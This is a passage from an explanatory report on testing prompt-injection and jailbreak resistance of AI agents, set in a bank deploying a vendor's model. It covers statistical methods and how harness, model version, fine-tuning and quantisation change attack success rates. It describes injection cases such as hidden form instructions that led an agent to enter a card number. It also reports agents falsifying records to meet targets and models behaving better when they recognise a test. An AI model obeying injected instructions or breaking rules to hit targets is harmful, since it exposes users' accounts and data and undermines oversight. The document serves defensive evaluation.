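To take this into account, Kaur compares two possibilities, that the system is insecure and that it is acceptably secure. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is insecure, divided by its probability if the system is secure. Let *p_u* be the attack success rate for an insecure system and *p_s* the rate for a secure one. After *n* independent failures, the ratio is

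[(1 − *p_u*)/(1 − *p_s*)]^*n*.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is insecure by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 means the clean result is strong evidence of security.

Suppose the bank would accept an attack success rate of 0.5% but not 1%, and considers the two equally likely. The vendor's result of 300 clean attempts is (0.99/0.995)^300, or about 0.22, times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.5% rate. This lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 18%.

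In Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is also half the unacceptable one. When the unacceptable rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the system is insecure. When it is 0.1%, a secure system and an insecure one would both usually pass a test of 520 prompts. Passing that test would multiply the odds of insecurity by 0.77, which would only lower a probability of 50% to about 44%.

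To reach a chosen ratio *τ* (tau), a tester needs at least ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p_u*)/(1 − *p_s*)] clean attempts. For low rates this is close to −ln *τ* / (*p_u* − *p_s*), so if both rates of harm are ten times lower, the tester needs about ten times as many attempts.

| Reduction in the odds that the system is insecure | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
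| To a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The costs of a mistake determine which row the bank needs. In Kaur's rule, *τ* is 1/(*L* × *O*), where *O* is the odds before the test that the system is insecure, and *L* is the cost of deploying an insecure system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. If *L* is 100 and the odds are even, the bank needs a ratio of 0.01, or 915 clean attempts at the 1% level. With the same odds, the vendor's 300 would be enough only if an insecure deployment cost no more than about 4.5 times as much as a delay. That might be true for an email assistant, but it seems unlikely for an agent that can empty an account.

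Any limit on the number of attempts also limits how far a clean result can shift belief, a maximum Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark (a fixed set of prompts) of feasible size can certify that such rare harms are absent. The 100,000 figure is an assumption, and a rich developer could afford more prompts, but a benchmark ten times larger would lower that threshold only tenfold.

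Kaur accepts that clean results have some value. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, finding no successful attacks in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate more than finding one would. Even one success would favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% rate should produce about five. The bank should still take that success seriously, since a thief needs only one attack that can be repeated.

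### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Kaur's limit applies to independent draws at a fixed rate, and better sampling methods can get around part of it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied answers to 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always using the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

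To avoid collecting 10,000 answers each time, the team altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the extra harmful answers, they weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

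A model's developer could use this method, but the bank would need access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies only to one exact request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and an attacker would look for the wording that raises it most.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in extreme ways, using only its answers. The researchers send the model random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, generate variations of them, and repeat. If 10% of the random prompts reach the first level of severity, 10% of the variations reach the second, and 10% of the next batch reach the third, then a random prompt has a 0.1% chance of reaching the third level. They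 used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

These probabilities apply to the prompts that the method generates, which come from a mathematical formula and look nothing like a forged invoice. Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Rare-event methods could let the bank test known attacks with less computation, but the bank would still have to find those attacks another way.

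### A test has to separate secure systems from insecure ones

A benchmark needs thousands of prompts to detect a rare weakness because even an insecure system passes most of them. A skilled attacker can provide far more evidence per trial. To show this, Kaur replaces *p_u* and *p_s* with the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an insecure system and against a secure one.

Suppose a campaign has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the system is insecure and a 0.1 chance if it is secure. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9, and a 50% probability that the system is insecure falls to 10%. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% rate. If a second, independent campaign also failed, the probability would fall to about 1%.

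Now suppose the chances are 0.9 and 0.85. This attacker is as successful as the first against insecure systems, but also breaks most secure ones. One failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, so the probability that the system is insecure only falls from 50% to 40%. Five failures in a row give a ratio of 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure by the first attacker. If both chances were 0.9, a failure would provide no evidence.

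Kaur chose these numbers for illustration. In a real case, the fixed injections failed against GPT-5 Mini with and without a defence, so their chance of success was the same in both conditions and close to zero.

The vendor can estimate the first chance with a positive control, a system it knows is insecure, such as its own assistant with the safeguards off. The control has to have the kind of weakness the bank is worried about. Suppose 60 of the 300 attacks succeed against the unprotected assistant and none against the protected one. The safeguards then almost certainly do something, but safeguards that let through one attack in 500 would still have a 55% chance of passing the test.

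The second chance is harder to estimate, because nobody has a system they know to be secure. Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which can only understate the evidence. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. If the control doesn't do the same, the vendor will overestimate how much a failed attack proves.

### Failing to find a difference

The bank could also test its own agent and compare the results. Suppose it makes 100 attempts and one succeeds, while the vendor had no successes in 300. If the two systems were equally secure, a single success among the 400 attempts would fall among the bank's 100 a quarter of the time. The difference is far from statistically significant, which somebody at the bank may wrongly report as evidence that the two systems performed the same. The test was too small to detect a difference that would matter, since one success in 100 is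 consistent with a success rate of up to about 4.7% for the bank's agent.

The same mistake is common in claims about compressed language models, which are cheaper versions of larger ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed about as well as its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

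That largest negligible difference is the equivalence margin. Let *d* be the attack success rate in the target deployment minus the rate in the source, and *m* the margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the systems differ and tries to reject two hypotheses:

- *d* ≤ −*m*, meaning that the target is more secure by at least the margin
- *d* ≥ *m*, meaning that the target is less secure by at least the margin

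If the data reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the systems are equivalent within the margin. This test is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for *d* lies between −*m* and *m*.

Suppose a strong attack succeeds 5% of the time against the vendor's assistant and 6% of the time against the bank's agent, and the equivalence margin is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts on each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the bank has found neither a significant difference nor equivalence. With 5,000 attempts on each, the interval runs from 0.25 to 1.75 points, so the systems are equivalent within the margin and the difference is statistically significant. These conclusions are compatible, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports both for one change of harness.

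The bank has no reason to object if its agent is more secure than the vendor's, so it can drop the first hypothesis and test only whether the agent is worse by the margin or more. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. In the example, 1,000 attempts on each system would still be too few, because the top of the interval is 2.7 points.

When the vendor's result is clean, the bank can bound how much worse its own agent is by testing only that agent. The vendor's true attack success rate can't be below zero, so the bank's agent can't be worse by more than its own attack success rate. If 300 independent attempts on the bank's agent all fail, the bank can conclude at 95% confidence that its agent is less than one percentage point worse than the vendor's assistant or any other system.

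### Choosing the margin and the number of attacks

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare how models answer questions, because the gaps that mattered in that comparison were 30 to 48 points. For a payment agent, a margin of 5 points would allow 500 extra successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. The bank should set its margin based on the losses it can bear, before it sees any results.

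Small margins are expensive. The bank can save some attempts by running the same attacks on both systems, because the number it needs then depends on how often the two results disagree. Singh puts the number at

*n* = *p_d* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/*m*)²,

where *p_d* is the share of attacks on which the systems disagree. If they disagree on one attack in 200 and the margin is a tenth of a point, the bank needs about 31,000 attacks. Halving the margin would quadruple this.

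Singh intends the formula to give equivalent systems an 80% chance of passing, and it does for the one-sided test. In the two-sided test, the result has to clear both limits, so two systems with exactly the same rate would pass only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 39% more attacks, and any real difference between the systems means even more are needed.

Equal success rates can also hide large differences. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical scores in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. Similarly, two agents could each fail against 5% of attacks, but one might send harmless emails while the other makes payments. The bank should compare the results attack by attack and set a separate margin for the attacks that would cost it the most.

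### Giving the vendor's result partial weight

If the bank's agent shares a model and safeguards with the vendor's assistant, ignoring the vendor's 300 attempts seems wasteful, but counting them in full would assume that the result carries over, which is what the bank wants to find out. Drug regulators have a similar problem when a company wants to use results from adults in a trial on children. The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) discusses several ways to give earlier evidence partial weight.

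A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible success rate (the prior) and updates it with the data. A power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power *w* between 0 and 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. With a weight of *w* = 0.2, this becomes (1 − *p*)^60, so the vendor's 300 clean attempts count as 60.

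In the table's scenario, the bank considers every success rate equally likely before it sees any data. It then adds the vendor's result at different weights and makes 100 attempts on its own agent.

| Weight | Vendor's attempts count as | If the bank's 100 attempts all fail: 95% probability that the rate is below | If 5 of the 100 succeed: average estimate of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
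| 0.2 | 60 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The last column shows the danger of giving the vendor's results full weight. Five successes in 100 should alarm the bank, but the vendor's clean record lowers the estimate to 1.5%. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that simply pooling two sources biases the results when their conditions differ.

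Other methods give the vendor's result less weight when it conflicts with the bank's. With a mixture prior, the bank might start with a 50% probability that the vendor's result applies in full and a 50% probability that it is irrelevant. After five successes in 100 attempts, the probability that it applies falls to about 6%. After three successes, however, it rises slightly to about 54%, even though there would be only a 1.5% chance of three successes in 400 attempts all falling among the bank's 100 if the systems were equally secure. The probability doesn't fall because the mixture's alternative, in which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, also predicts three successes poorly. The FDA recommends simulating such conflicts before the trial and repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors.

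No formula can set the initial weight. The FDA expects companies to justify it by the quality and relevance of the earlier data, including how recent the data are and any differences in the patients, the treatment conditions and how the trials measured outcomes. It also wants evidence that companies didn't pick only the favourable studies. In two diabetes cases, its reviewers accepted adult data because the disease works similarly in children, even though it progresses differently.

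The bank would need a comparable argument about why attacks fail. If the vendor's assistant resisted attacks because of a filter that the bank will also run, on the same kind of email and against the same kind of attack, the bank can defend giving the vendor's result substantial weight. If the assistant resisted because a person approved each outgoing message, the weight should be close to zero. The best support for the chosen weight would be a record of earlier cases where somebody tested both the source and the target, showing how much their results usually differed.

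The bank should also weight the vendor's evidence separately for each way into the system, because attackers will choose the one where that evidence is least relevant. The vendor never tested supplier invoices, so its 300 attempts should get no weight for attacks through invoices.

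## How results change when the same model runs in a different harness

The bank's agent will read email, as the vendor's assistant did, so the vendor's evidence should carry over best for that task. But the bank will run the model in a different harness, and changing the harness can undo a good result even when the model stays the same, as happened in the group-chat attacks on OpenClaw. In 2026, several teams measured this effect. One found that changing the harness multiplied a model's attack success rate by more than four, while another found that it made little difference.

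### Four places to stop an attack

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 papers and 68 open-source projects and found that most web agents, which operate a browser on the user's behalf, work in the same four stages. Suppose an employee asks a web agent to register the bank with a new supplier. The supplier's form has a field for a card number, which registration doesn't require, and a hidden text instruction for the agent to fill in every field.

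The agent begins by interpreting the goal. In 85% of the projects, a language model rewrites the user's request as a task description; the other projects pass it on unchanged. A precise description ("enter the name, address and tax number, and no payment details") gives the later stages something to check against. If the user is the attacker, the harness can also refuse the request at this point.

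When an agent reads a page containing hidden text meant to trick it, the harness determines how much of the page the model sees. The hidden text may never reach the model if the harness extracts only the fields relevant to the task, but if the harness passes on everything, the model has to recognise the trick itself.

A harness that repeats the employee's request each time the model plans its next step makes it easier for the model to detect that a card number is irrelevant to the request. Some harnesses divide planning among several model calls, which creates a new weakness. Wu and colleagues found cases in a harness called Agent-E where one call summarised a malicious page as a plan, and the next call followed that plan as a trusted instruction.

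Finally, the harness turns the plan into clicks and keystrokes. It's usually too late to stop an attack at this stage, because typing a number into a field looks the same whatever the reason for it. Four of the six open-source harnesses in the study use fixed rules here, and those rules stopped no attacks. The other two use a language model, which stopped fewer than 5% of the web-page attacks that reached this stage.

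The researchers tested individual design choices by changing one at a time and running samples of 100 attacks, always with GPT-4o as the model. Each of the last two columns gives the share of attacks stopped at that stage, out of those not stopped earlier.

| Stage | Change to the harness | Source of the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | Agent-E: less detailed instructions for interpreting requests | User | 76% | 54% |
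| Reading the page | Agent-E: show the model every page element | Web page | 57% | 51% |
| Planning | Browser Use: remove warnings about risky actions | User | 74% | 43% |
| Planning | Agent-E: remove warnings about risky actions | User | 93% | 70% |
| Planning | Skyvern 1.0: remove the reminder of the user's goal | Web page | 71% | 54% |
| Planning | Agent-E: show the planner the user's original request | Web page | 19% | 44% |

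Most of these changes affect only a few lines of instructions, and a bank building its own harness could easily leave them out. The evidence for filtering the page is weaker than the rest because a drop from 57% to 51% amounts to about five attacks. Catching a smaller share of attacks at one stage doesn't always mean that more succeed, because a later stage may catch them.

A harness can also cause a defence that works at first to fail later. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number, and the model refused to enter one. The harness failed to detect that the form had gone through, so it kept trying again. After several rounds, the model began to treat the field as necessary and entered the number, although its instructions still prohibited sharing sensitive information.

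### Telling a defence from a failure to do the task

If a test counts every failed attack as a defence, the least capable agents will look the most secure. For example, an agent that can't fill in a form can't leak a card number through it.

To distinguish defence from lack of capability, Wu and colleagues paired each of their 505 attack tasks with a harmless task that requires the same actions. If the attack tries to make the agent download a file, for example, the harmless version asks for the download without the malicious content. When an attack fails but the agent completes the harmless task, they count the failed attack as a defence. When the agent fails at both, they attribute the failure to a lack of capability and leave the pair out of the attack success rate.

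Excluding pairs where the agent failed at both tasks matters most for Agent-E, which did so in 39% of pairs. Its attack success rate is 20%, but it would have been 12% if those pairs had counted as defences. Skyvern 2.0 failed at both tasks in only 15% of pairs, and its rate is 42% instead of 36%. Agent-E is still more secure after the correction, but by a smaller margin.

The test pages recorded what each agent clicked and typed. This let the researchers score all the agents the same way, including commercial ones whose internal records they couldn't see.

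Paired tasks show that an agent could have carried out an attack, but not that it encountered the attack. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents encountered attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. In one set of tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness succeeded in 9.4% of all runs, but in 41.5% of the runs in which the agent used the file containing the attack. Another harness might lead the same model to use that file more often, and much of the apparent security would disappear. The bank should therefore ask how many of the vendor's 300 emails the model read.

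### Measuring the effects of harness and model

Wu and colleagues ran six open-source harnesses with seven models each. Across all 42 combinations, attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time. The average success rate for each harness ranged from 20% for Agent-E to 42% for SeeAct. Attacks succeeded less often against two commercial agents, Anthropic's (17%) and Google's (15%), but the researchers could test these only with their built-in models.

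The safest harness depends on the attacker. Prompt injections succeeded 8% of the time in Skyvern 1.0 and 25% in Agent-E, while harmful requests from the user succeeded 33% of the time in Skyvern 1.0 and 8% in Agent-E. A bank that trusts its staff but not its suppliers' websites would prefer Skyvern 1.0, even though Agent-E has the lower average attack success rate.

Some test pages contained an unsafe element, such as a card-number field in a course-selection form, but no injected instructions or deceptive text. In SeeAct, these pages led to the unsafe action 50.0% of the time, slightly more often than pages with explicit injections (49.4%). A detector that searches for malicious instructions would find nothing to flag on the pages without injections.

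To separate the influences on the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model of this form:

log-odds of success = harness + model + (harness × model) + attack type + task

The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds. The task term accounts for some tasks being harder than others for every system, which is necessary because every system faced the same tasks. The term in brackets is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of a harness depends on the model inside it.

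The harness, the model and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁴⁵. Values this small effectively rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the effects. Leaving out the tasks an agent couldn't do might have distorted the comparison, since the missing tasks differ between agents. The researchers repeated the analysis with those cases relabelled in the most extreme ways, and all three effects remained significant.

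These rates aren't a forecast for current systems. The newest models in the open-source comparison were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks came from earlier studies and did not adapt to each agent.

### Why separate scores don't add up

The interaction matters to the bank because it rules out a tempting shortcut, which is to take a published score for the model, add a penalty for the harness, and skip the test. In this invented example, the bank knows every attack success rate except the one for model B in its own harness:

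| | Vendor's harness | Bank's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% |
| Model B | 8% | Unknown |

The bank's harness adds 4 points to model A's result, so the bank might predict 12% for model B and choose model A. If a test of model B in the bank's harness then gives 3%, the prediction was wrong by 9 points and the bank chose the worse model.

Changing the harness can reverse which of two models is more vulnerable to attack. When Wu and colleagues moved from Agent-E to Skyvern 1.0, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 16% to 38%, while the rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 25% to 8%. The rates don't cover exactly the same tasks, because each leaves out those the agent couldn't do, but they clearly don't support applying one "Skyvern penalty" to every model.

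Some interactions are less of a problem because, unlike reversals, they disappear when success rates are compared on a different scale. If a new harness raises one model's rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 60%, the increases differ in percentage points, but the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25 in both cases. The bank could therefore predict one increase from the other.

### How much a new harness can change the result

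Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, found an even larger effect in general-purpose agents. They built 128 simulated cases in which an agent has an ordinary task and comes across an attacker's instructions in something it handles, such as a setup guide, an email or a stored note. They ran each case three times with four models in three harnesses, and got these attack success rates:

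| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 completed 95% of its ordinary tasks in OpenClaw and 93% in Nanobot, so the difference isn't explained by it being less capable in Nanobot. That explanation is harder to rule out for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed 94.5% of its ordinary tasks in OpenClaw but only 80% in Nanobot. The same change of harness can also affect models in opposite directions. Moving from Nanobot to Hermes raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points for DeepSeek and lowered it by 12 for MiniMax.

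Another model, GPT-5.4, judged these results. On a sample of 360 runs, it agreed with rule-based checks of attack success about 90% of the time. Errors at that rate could account for some of the smaller gaps in the table, but not a 42-point gap.

In one case, GLM-5.2 gave out newly issued credentials in the OpenClaw harness but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that such results differ because the harnesses label a message's source and what it authorises differently. They didn't isolate this cause by changing only the labels, so it remains a plausible guess.

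Their results also show why the bank shouldn't judge security from an agent's warnings. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 flagged a specific security risk in 92% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 55%, so in at least 47% of runs the agent flagged a risk and the attack still succeeded.

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 during simulated professional work succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw (Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with tighter limits on files and network access) and 48.6% in Nanobot. If each harness was tested on 120 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.6-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot would run from about −4 to 21 points, so chance could explain the gap. The percentages published for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 72 cases better than 120, and a sample that small would widen the interval.

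The breakdown by channel is more relevant to the bank. Email attacks succeeded 45% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot, while skill-file attacks succeeded 55% of the time in OpenClaw and 50% in Nanobot. If these differences are real, a claim about email attacks would transfer less well between harnesses than a claim based on the overall figures.

Nanobot had the highest rate in this study, but in HarnessRisk it had a lower rate than OpenClaw with all four models. The two teams used different models, attacks and versions of Nanobot. Choosing a harness because it was safest in someone else's test would be unwise.

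### An average near zero can hide large changes

The October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* covers 60,112 scored answers from six models. It measures bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions). It does not measure resistance to attack, so the bank can't use the results to estimate how often an injection would work. The results do show how misleading an average effect can be, even in a large study with an equivalence margin of 2 points fixed before data collection.

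The study put the same questions to each model directly and through three harnesses. The ReAct harness has the model reason in steps and lets it use simple tools. The multi-agent harness calls the model a second time to criticise its first answer, which it may then revise. The map-reduce harness splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin for treating the results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

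Although the multi-agent harness had a small effect on average, it raised truthfulness scores by 4 points and lowered accuracy by 17 points on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

The harness also moved models' scores in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average score improved by only 0.4 points, so someone who read only the average would wrongly conclude that the harness made no difference to either model.

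Part of the 7.3-point drop came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the map-reduce harness split them up, it usually did not pass the options to the calls that worked on the parts. In a follow-up on 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

The bank's harness could lose a security instruction in the same way, for example by shortening a long email thread or splitting an invoice into parts. If the label marking the text as untrusted disappears, the model no longer has the information it relied on in the vendor's test. The bank can check for this by logging the exact text that reaches the model.

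### Does the model matter more than the harness?

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude that the security of coding agents depends mainly on the model. They developed each attack against one combination of harness and model, then replayed it on others. Swapping the model inside a harness changed the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 points, while swapping the harness around a model changed it by at most 9.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the models compared in all four harnesses, ranging from 27.6% to 29.4%. The researchers advise developers to choose a secure model first, and only then choose an agent based on its tools.

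This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average attack success rates in each study, except that the last row gives gaps for individual models and harnesses.

| Study | Gap between harnesses | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 22 points (6 harnesses) | 19 points (7 models) |
| Bai and colleagues | 22 points (3 harnesses) | 43 points (4 models) |
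| Wei and colleagues | 9 points (3 harnesses, one model) | 35 points (5 models, one harness) |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 9 points (4 harnesses) | 22 to 31 points |

The model made more difference than the harness in three of the four studies, but these gaps depend heavily on which models and harnesses each team included. Adding one very weak model would widen the gap in the right-hand column even with the same harnesses, so the table can't give a general ratio between the two effects.

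The harness made little difference in the coding study, *Trojan Horse*, and this needs explaining. GLM-5.2's rate varied by less than 3 points across the harnesses in that study, but by 42 points across those in HarnessRisk. Both studies included OpenClaw.

The most likely reason is the kind of attack. Bai and colleagues designed their cases around things the harness manages, such as settings, extensions, stored memory and permissions, which harnesses handle very differently. The attacks on coding agents were in the software projects themselves, which every coding harness has to let the model read and run. Replaying attacks may also have narrowed the gaps between harnesses, since an attacker who adapted to each one could have looked for weaknesses specific to that harness.

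The choice of harnesses probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues deliberately picked web agents with different designs, while the four harnesses in the coding study all did the same job on the same projects. HarnessRisk and *Trojan Horse* shared only one harness, OpenClaw, so their results can't separate the effect of the harnesses from the effect of the attacks. That would require running both sets of attacks on the same harnesses and models.

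Differences in scoring seem less important. The coding study's figures are more reliable because it checked for concrete effects instead of relying on a model's judgement, but the judge in HarnessRisk makes too few errors to explain most of the gap for GLM-5.2. Averaging may hide more of the difference between harnesses. In one group of 22 attacks in the coding study, 14 succeeded against GLM-5.2 in one harness and 8 in another, although with so many groups, some gaps of that size will be due to chance.

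The bank has already chosen the vendor's model, so it needs to know how that model behaves in the bank's own harness, which it can't learn from a ranking of models. The advice to choose the model first is sensible for a company that hasn't yet done so.

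## How results change when the model is updated, adapted or hosted elsewhere

When the bank tests the vendor's model in its own harness, the result applies to that model on that date. The developer may later release a new version, the bank may train the model further on its own invoices, or an engineer may compress it to save money. The bank may also move to another cloud company or start paying suppliers who write in a language the tests didn't cover. Any of these can change the attack success rate, even if the harness stays the same.

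### A new version under the same product name

A new version of a model has usually had further training, which can change what it refuses to do. It may also follow instructions better, including an attacker's.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In one kind of attack, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote each request based on the target's replies. In the other, it reworded each request once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

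| Attack | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The model seems three times as easy to jailbreak after the update, though some of the increase may come from better attacks, because Franco also switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds. Running the new attacker against the old Fable 5 would have shown how much the attacks contributed. The bank can make this comparison if it retests while the old version is still available.

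*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of old and new models on the same 40 scenarios, each with two sets of instructions. The scenarios have no attacker. Instead, the agent has a target it can meet only by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patient records to fill a clinical trial. Violations rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. They fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but chance could explain that fall and the changes in the other six pairs.

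Updating a model often makes it harder to jailbreak, but not always. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell in newer ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found that an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Google's first Gemma model, then 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% against the next three generations. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, but every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

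Mitra also tested Gemma 3 with attacks developed against other Gemma generations, and only 4.5% to 6.7% worked. A bank that reran only its saved attacks after such an update would have badly underestimated the risk, because the new model had different weaknesses.

Saved attacks are still useful for finding what has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple drift statistic,

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

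where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or taking an action. If 12 of 300 saved requests get a different outcome from the new version, *D* is 4%. Those 12 may be improvements, so somebody has to read them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends blocking an update until it passes such checks, which the bank can do only if it controls when the update arrives.

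### Fine-tuning on the bank's own data

Fine-tuning is further training on a deployer's own examples. If the bank's examples all show an agent completing payments, they train the model to comply but never to refuse. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which builds on that work, the attack success rate sometimes reaches its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

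*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), the closest comparison to the bank's case, tested models before and after training on harmless web-navigation and coding tasks. The trained models completed more ordinary tasks, but also carried out more harmful ones and refused them less often. Commercial models trained on coding tasks changed in the same way. These tests measured whether models would carry out or refuse harmful tasks, so they don't show how the bank's agent would respond to instructions hidden in an invoice.

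Further training can make a model less safe even when the training data doesn't involve agents. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems and found a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than harmful data caused. A training method designed to protect refusals prevented much of the loss.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models and found that refusals had weakened in some but not in others. Even in the weakened models, internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model can comply with a request despite internally representing it as harmful.

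*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reduce refusals of harmless requests. In the same study, models with additional safety training usually had the lowest attack success rates before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could still raise their rates substantially, most of all under a jailbreak called AIM. A retest that used only plain harmful requests could miss this increase.

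The bank has particular reason for caution because invoices consist largely of lists and numbers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning examples containing lists or mathematical formats damaged safety the most. The paper also found that fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent, so the bank should retest after every training run, even one that only adds examples to the old ones.

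### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, which makes the file about a quarter of its original size. The rounding slightly alters the model's calculations. The first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses, so a small error there can change the rest of the answer.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued. In the other, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening.

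| Model | Change in harmful continuations | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and human grading suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so the drop is not clearly an improvement.

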